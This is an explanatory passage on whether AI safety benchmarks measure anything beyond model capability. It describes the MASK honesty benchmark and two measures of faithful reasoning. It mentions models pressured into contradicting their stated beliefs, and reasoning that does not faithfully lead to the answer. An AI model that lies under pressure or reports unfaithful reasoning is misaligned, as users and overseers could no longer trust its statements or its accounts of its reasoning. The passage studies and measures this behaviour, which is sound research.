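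Defenders of these benchmarks can also argue that ability makes models safer in some ways. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. A safety score that correlates highly with capability can therefore still be accurate, but a rise in that score is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything beyond what a larger model would have brought. The belief that a benchmark measures safety because it is designed to has been overturned for the preference benchmarks and needs checking for the rest. It lasted because a score was an easy proxy and because groups reused the same few benchmarks and inherited the same flaw.

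Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly scores on new safety benchmarks correlate with ability. In 2025 several members of the group released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. It counts a lie only if the second answer contradicts the first, so a model isn't penalized for being sincerely wrong. More capable models knew more but did not score higher on honesty.

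Two newer measures of faithful reasoning also appear to be distinct from ability. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a deliberately wrong argument into a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer follows from what the model has written, so a model can be faithful and still be wrong. Across combinations of models and tasks, the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with ability is only a minimum requirement for a safety benchmark, which could meet it and still fail to measure safety.
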